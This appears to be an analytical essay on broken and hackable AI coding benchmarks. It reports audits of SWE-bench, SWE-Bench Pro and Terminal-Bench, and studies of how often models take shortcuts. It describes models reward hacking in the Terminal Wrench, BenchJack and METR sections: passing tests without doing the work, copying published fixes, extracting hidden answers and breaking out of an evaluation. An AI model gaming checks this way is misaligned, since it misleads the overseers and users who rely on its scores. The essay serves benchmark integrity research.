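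SWE-bench Verified still contained many flawed tasks. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

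In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one task is to make diagrams from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show the types that programmers have declared in their code. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name but the task description never mentions. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails because the tests crash on loading.

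In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the report did not ask for. The developers of sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, fixed three problems with a function in a single change. The benchmark's task describes only one, a missing root of zero in certain equations, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the audited tasks had other faults.

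OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% defect rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Of the 138 tasks it picked, 59.4% is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model with no inside knowledge that solved every other task would score 418 out of 500, just under 84%. The best score at the time, 80.9%, means about 95 failures, and faulty tests could explain as many as 82 of them. If they do, getting better at programming could have raised the leading model's score by less than three percentage points.

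Models can exceed the 84% figure, however. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible, and its tests of what several models had memorized suggested that they had seen some of the answers in training. Six weeks later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on that document, reports that the model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, or about 469 tasks. The model must therefore have passed at least 51 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had judged flawed.

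Memorization could explain this, but the notes also say that the model's gains held up after Anthropic filtered out tasks it might have remembered. A strong model may also be good at guessing the developers' function names from the conventions in the rest of the code. And some of the 82 tasks may have been less broken than the engineers thought. An outsider would need to know which 82 tasks they were to tell these explanations apart. OpenAI released every reviewer's ratings in 2024, but the 2026 post doesn't link to a similar file and identifies only a few tasks.

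The audit also left out 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. The tests for these tasks may accept bad solutions, which an audit of failures will not detect. The 82 tasks are therefore a minimum count, and almost all of them are false fails.

Some tasks do not run reliably. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* excludes 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they fail unpredictably on Epoch's computers, for instance when a test needs internet access. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 tasks, and Anthropic reported Sonnet 3.7's on 489. Excluding tasks can change a score by as much as a typical gap between rival models. A score of 75% on 477 tasks would become 71.6% if the other 23 counted as failures.

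### The replacement that OpenAI withdrew

In the same February post, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. It cited evidence that models had memorized fewer of the answers, but presented no audit of the tests.

OpenAI published that audit in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then had AI agents inspect the code, run tests and study failed attempts for those 286 tasks several times over. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review of the same 286, five software engineers examined each task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and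 withdrew its recommendation.

The tasks had familiar faults. Some tests were too strict and others checked too little. Some instructions were misleading, and others left out things that the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* relays an example from a library catalogue project, in which the instruction asks for one space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instruction fails.

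The top score on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could have scored that high. The table gives the minimum number of passes that came from tasks OpenAI judged broken, assuming the model passed every sound task.

| | Agent pipeline | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
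| Tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Minimum passes on broken tasks | 56 (7.7 points) | 105 (14.4 points) |
| Possible scores on the other tasks | 73–100% | 70–100% |

At least 8 to 14 points of the top score therefore came from tasks judged broken, and probably more, because the model is unlikely to have passed every sound task.

Tests that check too little account for some of these passes. The pipeline flagged this as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%, or about 69. Even if the model passed all of these tasks, at least 26 other passes by the pipeline's count, and 36 by the engineers', came from tasks whose main fault should have made correct solutions fail. The model may have guessed well, remembered the answer, or found it. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro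 in June after seeing some models copy solutions from a project's stored history.

The last row of the table matters most to somebody using the score. On the sound tasks alone, the same model could have scored anywhere from 70% to 100%, depending on how many broken tasks it passed, so the audit does not establish that 80.3% was too high. A developer with a list of the broken tasks could remove them and recalculate the score in minutes, but OpenAI's July post doesn't link to such a list either.

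The two reviews also differed in the faults they found. The engineers' categories overlapped with the pipeline's in 74% of cases, and the engineers were more likely to find several faults in one task. The largest difference was over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault more than twice as often as the pipeline did. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

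OpenAI also had an interest in the result. It published the audit on July 8, 2026, the day before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack. In Artificial Analysis's ranking, its earlier model GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark, GPT-5.5's overall score rose from 65 to 76 and overtook that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

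The criticism held up anyway. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which Scale AI, which created the benchmark, and the start-up Reflection AI repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. That total looks worse than OpenAI's partly because 223 of the repairs changed only files used in grading, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary. A better comparison is the 89 tasks the auditors discarded and the 141 in which the tests demanded something the instruction never stated (22 tasks are in both groups). The best system solves 99.4% of the repaired set. Newer models account for part of that increase, but such a high score would be impossible if many of the remaining tests still rejected correct work.

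### Language models as auditors

Terminal-Bench 2.0 had a more thorough review than most benchmarks. Each of its 89 tasks received an average of three hours of human attention, and its makers also used an agent to look for ways of cheating. Jonathan Gabor, a researcher who had worked on a benchmark of reward hacking, wanted to see whether a language model could still find faults. Gabor gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instruction, files, reference solution and tests for each task and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the requirements.

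Claude gave 15 tasks a rating of 3 or below. Gabor checked them by hand, rejected Claude's complaints about two and lacked the expertise to judge three more. That leaves ten tasks with confirmed faults, or 11% of the benchmark. The total would be 13 tasks if the three unjudged ones are also faulty.

The task with the lowest rating asks the agent to recover lost changes to a website and merge them back into the main version. Its author left finished copies of the files where the agent could see them, and the tests compare only the files' contents, so they do not check whether a merge took place. Another task asks the agent to write a pattern that finds internet addresses in a log. The reference solution breaks the instructions by accepting some badly formed addresses, and no test includes such an address.

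Both faults allow false passes, which a question about test coverage should reveal. Gabor did not ask Claude to look for tests that reject good solutions, so the audit provides little evidence about those. Another task's instruction mentioned stealing a neural network's weights, which triggered OpenAI's content filter, so an OpenAI model would fail without attempting the work.

Gabor was a research fellow at Fulcrum, which builds a system for such audits, and so had some reason to want the method to work. But the benchmark's own maintainers proposed fixes to 22 tasks and later released a corrected version, 2.1, so the three hours of review per task had evidently not been enough.

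*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor, also a Claude model, found major issues in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but above 40% in medicine and in AI safety. Mathematics problems usually have a single answer to check, while benchmarks in the fields with the highest rates often depend on complicated marking schemes or on another model's judgment.

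The auditor's mistakes make these rates less reliable. When human experts checked 56 of the major issues, they fully upheld 73% and at least partly upheld 91%. The auditor also missed 7 of the 21 separate issues in the Terminal-Bench maintainers' fixes, though it found the other 14 without seeing those fixes. False alarms raise the 25.7% figure and missed issues lower it, so it could be about right even though many individual verdicts are wrong. The auditor independently flagged both the pylint and the sympy tasks.

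Wang and colleagues published their verdict on every task, so scores can be recalculated without the faulty ones, which OpenAI's posts do not allow. When they removed the tasks with issues, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. This suggests that the faults lowered scores more than they raised them. Part of the increase may be less informative, because removing any group of tasks that models often fail will raise the average.

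These audits are cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes another automated auditor that checked 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15, or about 30 cents each. Tasks are priced at $200 to $2,000, so cost is a poor reason for a vendor to skip this kind of check.

Deciding which complaints are right is the laborious part. In the SWE-Bench Pro repair, automated audits flagged 200 tasks (a separate count from OpenAI's 200), and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the complaints, or about two hours per task. They rejected the complaints about 45 tasks. For 26 of those, the complaint was that the instruction gave away the solution. A maintainer who acted on every complaint without checking would have changed or discarded many sound tasks.

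### Faults that appear only in attempts

Some faults are very hard to notice until somebody tries the task. One task in SWE-Bench Pro asks the agent to list the applications on a Mac, and to use the name of an application's folder if it can't read the proper name. Agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test checks for "Sample" because the developers' solution removes the ending. Dan and colleagues first had an agent compare each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution, and it flagged 161 tasks. They then had a model read the failed attempts of four agent set-ups, and this flagged 39 more.

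Wang and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran their auditor twice on several benchmarks, once with only the tasks and once with recorded attempts as well. On average, the audit without attempts caught 53% of the major issues found with them. A lack of useful attempts may also be why three reviewers per task missed so much in 2024. The best agents then solved about 20% of the original SWE-bench, so there were few good solutions for bad tests to reject.

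Examining failed attempts helps auditors find false fails, but to find false passes they have to examine successful attempts, which few audits do. In 403 of the 480 tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired or removed, the main fault was a kind that makes correct solutions fail. In only 56 was it a kind that makes a task too easy or lets incomplete work pass.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined passing attempts. For each one, an AI agent searched the instruction for requirements the attempt might not meet and wrote a new test for each suspected gap. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the attempt failed it, and a reviewing agent agreed that the instruction required the behaviour being tested.

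By this standard, 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks were false passes. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, which Artificial Analysis chose to replace SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSWE had this high share even though its developers wrote its tests by hand specifically to avoid weak ones. If no correct solution failed, the SWE-Bench Pro result implies a false-pass rate *a* of about 24% in the earlier score formula.

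Yao and colleagues apply a strict standard, overturning a pass if even one requirement is unmet. In one example, a program handles reversed lists correctly except when a list is assigned to itself. Many users would still call that feature finished. AI agents also wrote and judged the new tests, so some of the verdicts may be mistaken. Even if half of the verdicts were mistaken, about one pass in six would be false.

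They also measured how much an auditor can find without seeing any attempts. On three of the benchmarks, an agent read each task's instruction, tests and reference solution, then wrote extra tests for what the existing ones seemed to miss. Those tests caught 13.4% of the false passes that the full audit had found. When the agent also studied a few sampled attempts per task, and the auditors ran the resulting tests on all the others, the share rose to 72.4%. However, the tests based on sampled attempts also rejected many attempts that the full audit had accepted.

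*TestJack* requires a test that anyone can run, so its findings don't rest only on reviewers' opinions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) does the same for false fails in an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training. When a model suspects that a test is too strict, it has to write a different solution that follows the instruction and show that the test rejects it. A model still decides whether that solution is a reasonable reading of the instruction, but anyone who doubts the verdict can read the code and run the test.

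## Attacking the tasks: how many can be passed without being solved

When people audit tasks by reading them, somebody has to notice a weak test. In adversarial review, researchers instead tell a model to pass the verifier without doing the work, and if it succeeds, the task is hackable. A model told to cheat may solve the task anyway, so a second model, the judge, reads the record of each passing attempt and separates shortcuts from real solutions.

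Two groups ran large attacks of this kind in 2026. One found that about a sixth of tasks were hackable, and the other got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving any of the tasks.

### The Terminal Wrench audit

Bercovich recommends running a "please hack" version of every new task before release, and automated this for tasks proposed to Terminal-Bench. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to five open benchmarks of command-line work, adding a passage to each task's instructions that told the agent to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. The agent could explore its working environment but was not given the verifier's code.

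The first stage consisted of more than 40,000 attempts at 1,860 tasks. The judge labelled each attempt a serious exploit, a less serious hack, a legitimate solution or a failure to earn any reward. At least one hack turned up in 395 tasks. Bercovich and colleagues then attacked those tasks more persistently, and confirmed 331 as hackable after automated classification and manual spot checks. The attackers in the resulting dataset are Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, all leading models at the time.

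Two months later, the same researchers lowered the count to 323. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives this as 16% of 1,968 tasks. The 1,968 includes 108 tasks counted twice because some of the benchmarks overlap, while the 323 counts each task once. Dividing by the 1,860 distinct tasks gives 17.4%.

The dataset contains 6,289 attempts from the second stage, and 4,848 of them passed. The judge labelled 75% of the passes as hacks and the rest as legitimate solutions. Most of the legitimate ones came from Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the task properly in 42% of its attempts despite the instruction to cheat, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The number of hackable tasks an audit finds therefore depends on how often the attacking models follow the instruction to cheat, as well as on their skill.

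### How far to trust the judge

Zhong and colleagues checked by hand the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no false alarms. If those 49 are typical, the judge is unlikely to be wrong about more than roughly 6% of the hackable tasks, or about 20 of the 323. The check did not cover attempts that the judge called legitimate, so it does not show how many shortcuts the judge missed.

In a later experiment, Zhong and colleagues also had a judge review attempts by a model that had not been told to cheat. The judge flagged five successful attempts as shortcuts. On a manual check, one flag was a mistake and the other four were borderline.

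Some cases are borderline because people can disagree about what a task requires. One task in the dataset was to find suspicious requests from an application by capturing network traffic. The agent instead read the addresses in the application's source code and put them in its report. The verifier checked only the report, and the attempt is labeled a hack in the dataset. Yet Bercovich's own advice is to test outcomes, and by that standard the agent arguably completed the task.

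Most of the hacks are less debatable. In 62% of them, the agent's work passed the tests but contained no real logic. For example, one task asked for a program that reads diagnostic data and reports whether a disk is healthy. The names of the test files revealed the answers, so a program that ignored the data could pass. The verifier for another task checked that a settings file contained a required line, but not that the line had any effect. Only 12% of the hacks involved replacing or altering programs on the machine.

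### Mass production and careful review

*Terminal Wrench* reports the number of hackable tasks from each benchmark, so readers can compare a set that a model produced in bulk with sets that people wrote and reviewed.

| Source benchmark | Tasks | Hackable | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETA | 1,376 | 241 | 17.5% |
| Original Terminal-Bench | 233 | 36 | 15.5% |
| Terminal-Bench-Pro | 200 | 48 | 24.0% |
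| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 14 | 15.7% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-dev | 70 | 9 | 12.9% |

*SETA*, by Shen, Rainton and colleagues, describes mass-producing tasks from about 1,300 pairs of questions and answers about using computers. One agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each pair into a specification, and another wrote the environment, tests and reference solution. The researchers validated each task by checking that its reference solution passed the tests. This catches tests that reject the reference solution, but not tests that accept a bad solution.

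By contrast, *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) reports that practising engineers and people with advanced degrees wrote Terminal-Bench's tasks, usually one or two each, and other contributors reviewed them. Version 2.0 also had the three-hour reviews described earlier. Bercovich concludes that it is very hard to build a leading benchmark by producing tasks in volume, and that most benchmarks would be better with fewer tasks.

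The figures give little support to this view on hackability. SETA's rate is less than two percentage points above Terminal-Bench 2.0's, and 89 tasks are too few to detect such a small difference. A count of 14 would be unsurprising if Terminal-Bench's methods produced a hackable task anywhere from 10% to 25% of the time. The two Terminal-Bench rows also share 88 tasks, so they are not independent evidence.

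The reviewed benchmarks look worse in a more recent count. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues report that 409 of the 1,860 tasks (22%) are hackable. The table below counts each task once, except in the last column, which repeats tasks from the "other four" column.

| Count published in | SETA (1,376 tasks) | Other four (484 tasks) | All (1,860 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) |
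|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 241 (17.5%) | 90 (18.6%) | 331 (17.8%) | 14 (15.7%) |
| June 2026 | 238 (17.3%) | 85 (17.6%) | 323 (17.4%) | 13 (14.6%) |
| October 2026 | 238 (17.3%) | 171 (35.3%) | 409 (22.0%) | 47 (52.8%) |

In the October count, the reviewed benchmarks appear twice as hackable as SETA, the mass-produced one, but the count may not have treated the two groups alike. All 86 tasks added to the count since June come from the four reviewed benchmarks, while SETA's count has not changed. The June and October papers also report the same total of 3,632 hacks, which makes it hard to attribute the increase to new attacks.

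Other evidence also suggests that the earlier counts were too low. Zhong and colleagues' audit had found 28 hackable tasks among the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks they later used in a repair experiment. In that experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro made three new attempts at each unrepaired task, and a judge confirmed shortcuts in about 36 of the tasks. One model had found more hackable tasks than three models had found in the audit, so counts like these are best read as minimums.

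The comparison has other limits. SETA's tasks could be worse in ways this attack does not test, such as rejecting good solutions. All five benchmarks are open, so the audit can't show whether vendors' tasks are more hackable than volunteers'. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 figures are for an old version. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that version 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks.

### BenchJack and its near-perfect scores

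Wang, Li and colleagues at Berkeley (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026) attacked whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks. They built BenchJack, an auditing system that runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. BenchJack reads a benchmark's code and finds the points where the evaluation software handles something the tested agent controls. It lists the flaws, then writes a program to earn the highest possible score without solving any tasks.

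The program must start the benchmark in the official way and can use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. Because it does not try to solve the tasks, its score is evidence that the attack worked.

BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The exception was AgentBench, which combines several different kinds of test. The attack worked on all of AgentBench's database tasks, but its overall success rate there was below 90%. In an earlier audit of eight benchmarks by Berkeley researchers, the attacking agent scored 100% on five and about 100% on a sixth, according to Research & Development World.

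BenchJack listed 219 flaws in the ten benchmarks, and Wang, Li and colleagues sort these flaws into eight classes of design mistake. For each class, the table shows which benchmarks had a major flaw, meaning one that directly made the attack possible.

| Design mistake | Major flaw in |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share a machine or a running program | Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench |
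| The agent can read or download the answers | MLE-bench, WebArena |
| The grader runs code that the agent supplied | NetArena, AgentBench |
| A judging model receives the agent's answer with nothing to separate it from the judge's own instructions | None |
| The grader matches text so loosely that wrong answers can pass | WebArena |
| The grader checks something easier than the task | MLE-bench |
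| The grader trusts results that the agent could have changed | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| The agent has permissions the task does not need | None |

A successful attack proves only the flaws it uses. The rest of the 219 are an AI auditor's findings, and Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that some might be harmless alone. Unnecessary internet access, for instance, does little damage if there is nothing useful online. The total is therefore a poor measure of how insecure the benchmarks are. Most of the flaws affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task can matter more than dozens that affect one task each.

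### Why the two results differ so much

Both studies tested Terminal-Bench. *Terminal Wrench* first counted about 16% of the tasks in version 2.0 as hackable, while BenchJack passed nearly all of the benchmark's tasks. BenchJack could read the verifiers, which the *Terminal Wrench* attackers could not see. It also looked for weaknesses in the software that runs every task, whereas the weaknesses those attackers found were mostly specific to one task.

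Zeng and colleagues measured how seeing the verifier affected attacks on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Three models attacked each task three times with the verifier hidden and three times with it visible. The table gives the share of tasks in which at least one attempt passed by a shortcut.

| Attacking model | Verifier hidden | Verifier visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.6% | 98.0% |
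| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 100% |

When they can see the verifier, all three models come close to BenchJack's result. Their rates differ in the hidden column, so hackability also depends on the attacker. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeds more than twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the models in the original audit. These rates do not apply to Terminal-Bench as a whole, because Zeng and colleagues chose tasks that a weaker model could solve. GPT-5.6-Sol also judged all the attempts, including its own.

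An attacker that knows about a weakness shared across tasks does not need to see the verifier. Zhong and colleagues kept the verifiers hidden from Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave it descriptions of eight published attacks on the software around the tests, some of them from the Berkeley researchers' earlier audit. For each of the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, at least one of the eight attacks succeeded.

A benchmark can have flaws in both its shared software and its individual tasks. Zeng and colleagues blocked many attacks on the shared software by moving grading to a separate machine, and the share of the 102 tasks on which Claude Opus 5 succeeded with published attacks fell from 100% to 27.5%. But the weak tests remained, and the model could still pass 99% of the tasks by a shortcut when it could see the verifier.

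The two rates are therefore compatible. Models from early 2026 found a shortcut in 16% of tasks with limited information, while an attacker who has studied how the whole benchmark works can get near-perfect scores.

### Possible and actual false passes

Both studies prove that false passes are possible, but neither shows that published scores contain many of them. In the earlier score formula, *a* was the false-pass rate among tasks that a model does not really solve. For false passes caused by reward hacking, *a* is the product of two quantities:

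*a* = *h* × *u*

Here *h* is the share of those tasks that are hackable, and *u* is how often the model takes a shortcut when one is available. Attack studies are designed to estimate something close to *h*. Researchers tell the model to cheat, which pushes *u* far above its normal level, so the results are little evidence of how the model behaves when asked only to do the task.

The difference can be large. Suppose a model really solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks and the verifier never rejects a correct solution. The table shows how many points shortcuts would add to its score, using three of the rates above as values of *h*.

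| Hackable share of unsolved tasks (*h*) | Added if the model always takes a shortcut | Added if it does so one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (all five benchmarks, October count) | 8.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 53% (Terminal-Bench 2.0, October count) | 21.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 100% (roughly BenchJack's result) | 40 points | 2 points |

Even on a completely hackable benchmark, a model that rarely takes shortcuts would gain only a couple of points. This calculation assumes that unsolved tasks are as hackable as the rest, which the audits have not shown.

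Some evidence suggests that the most powerful attacks are rare in practice. Zhong and colleagues describe the eight published attacks as "not exploited by agents in the wild". Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* says the most common loophole is a simpler one, in which agents find solutions on the internet.

Bercovich replies that the current behaviour of models does not matter: "Benchmarks have to be resistant to being gamed, or they are unworthy." This is a sound rule for people who build benchmarks, because a maintainer can reduce *h* but cannot control *u*, which may change with the next model. But the rule does not show that past scores were inflated, since that depends on what the models did.

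Bercovich's standard is also impossible to meet for some tasks as they stand. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a Terminal-Bench task that requires the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. Inside the test environment, a securely destroyed file and an ordinary deleted one look the same, so no verifier there can check whether the agent overwrote the file. Under that standard, the maintainers would have to rebuild the environment or drop the task.

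## Watching real runs: how often models use shortcuts or remembered answers

An attack shows that a shortcut exists, but the shortcut's effect on published scores depends on how often models take it without being told to. Researchers can estimate this by running an ordinary evaluation and checking the trajectories, the recorded steps of each run, to see how the model earned each pass. Remembered answers are harder to find because a model can recall a solution from training without taking any visible step.

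### Published answers and supplied solutions

In 2026, the research group DebugML published an audit called *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*. It found that 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) on CyBench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, had used published answers. According to Superconductor, a company that tests coding agents, the audit found thousands of instances of cheating across more than 28 submissions to various benchmarks.

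Superconductor's own tests suggest that the rate of cheating varies a lot between models. Cheating was uncommon among the agents it tested before Grok 4.5, which showed evidence of cheating in 20 of 30 implementations. The sample is small and mixes several harnesses and effort settings.

Sometimes the harness supplies the answer. Terminal-Bench distinguishes reward hacking by an agent from cheating by a submitter, which means altering the benchmark or giving the agent information about specific tasks. The company OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program. The maintainers removed OpenBlock from the leaderboard, and the company apologised publicly. QuantFlow's agent uploaded each task's tests during setup, which the company called an accident. ForgeCode's agent starts by writing itself a file of notes, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet into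 that file. The maintainers rescored those runs as zero.

Anyone who used these entries to compare models would have credited the models with answers that came from the harness. Terminal-Bench now requires a trajectory for every passing run, and an AI judge reviews each trajectory, though submitters can challenge its verdicts.

### Copied fixes

The answers to SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are often on the public web because each project's developers have already made the requested change. The benchmark's environments also contained each project's full history, including that change. Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, reviewed runs and found that most models did not use this history. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 used it in more than 12% of the reviewed runs, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026).

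*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports a higher rate. The study comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5. An auditing agent read 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without seeing which had passed. In 57% of the runs, the model found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it took the fix from the project's history. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

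An environment can give a model reason to look for a known answer. In one task from a related benchmark, the agent tried to reproduce a bug in the program jq. The installed version was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and searched for the solution.

Poolside, another AI developer, saw this behaviour grow while training its model Laguna S 2.1. *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) reports that Poolside's judge flagged fewer than 2% of runs early in post-training, but later flagged over half of those on SWE-bench and related benchmarks. Researchers who read the flagged runs found that the model came across the original fix while looking into the problem, then applied it. Poolside added a short instruction not to use solutions found online, and the rate generally fell below 2% again, with exceptions on two other benchmarks.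 How often a model takes an available shortcut, *u* in the earlier formula, can therefore depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

Terminal-Bench has the same weakness. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), also from Poolside, lists version 2.0 among four benchmarks on which agents could find answers through web searches or stored project history. Appen's *When an Agent Passes the Test but Misses the Point* repeats an example from Poolside in which GPT-5.4 Codex searched the web for the commands used in a speedrun that matched its task. (A speedrun is a record of someone finishing a game as fast as possible.) Appen sells evaluation services and helped Poolside detect reward hacking, so it has an interest in the subject.

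Poolside argues that a coding agent should use solutions it finds online, and that is right for a customer with a common bug. A copied fix also repairs the software, so it should pass the verifier. But copied fixes are weak evidence that the agent can do other tasks of the same kind, because most bugs that customers want fixed have no published solution.

### How much copying adds to a score

To measure how much the copying raised scores, Jain reran the benchmarks with the project history removed and internet access limited to approved sources of software packages. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point.

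Opus 4.8 had earned about 55 of its 87 points with retrieved fixes, yet it lost only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them. If its results on the other tasks did not change, it must have solved about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had previously copied. It therefore did not need many of the answers it copied. The same may be true of Opus 4.6, which used the project history in more than 12% of Datacurve's reviewed runs but lost almost nothing in Jain's test, though the two studies also had different set-ups.

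The restricted score is also an inexact measure of unaided skill. Blocking the internet lowers the score by removing documentation that a programmer could fairly consult, but any repaired code still in package sources raises it.

Copying can still distort comparisons between models. The table shows some of Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses projects in several programming languages.

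| Model and effort setting | Normal access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.7 by 6.4 points with normal access but by 1.6 points with restricted access, so about three quarters of the apparent improvement disappears. Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, drops from third place in this table to last. Cursor favours benchmarks built from private code and has one of its own, but the result is more believable because its own model's score fell the most on SWE-Bench Pro.

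METR ran into a similar problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
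|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting a shortcut as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have solved the task without it. Discarding the runs avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

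### Observed rates and hackable tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs by OpenAI's o3 on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On RE-Bench, the model could read the whole scoring function. METR suggests this made the scoring easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to that option.

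On GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make existing software run faster, Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks that the correctness tests had missed.

More recently, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating by stronger models in its cybersecurity evaluations, where models have to find strings of text hidden in simulated computer systems. Every model it checked had tried to cheat. The Decoder gives rates for five models over 475 runs each, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

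At least 16% of runs that appeared to succeed at tasks that take people eight hours or more involved cheating, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's findings (METR, 2026). In August 2026, METR reported on OpenAI agents that had broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently in large part to learn how it was scored.

| Evaluation | Rate | Share of what |
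|---|---|---|
| CyBench (DebugML) | 3.4% | Successful runs |
| Cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | 7.8–14.1% | All runs |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 (Datacurve) | Over 12% | Reviewed runs |
| Tasks of eight hours or more (METR) | At least 16% | Successful runs |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 (Jain) | 63% | Successful runs |

METR's 16% is a share of successful runs. Bercovich and colleagues' revised figure is also 16%, but it is the share of tasks that models could pass by a shortcut when told to look for one.

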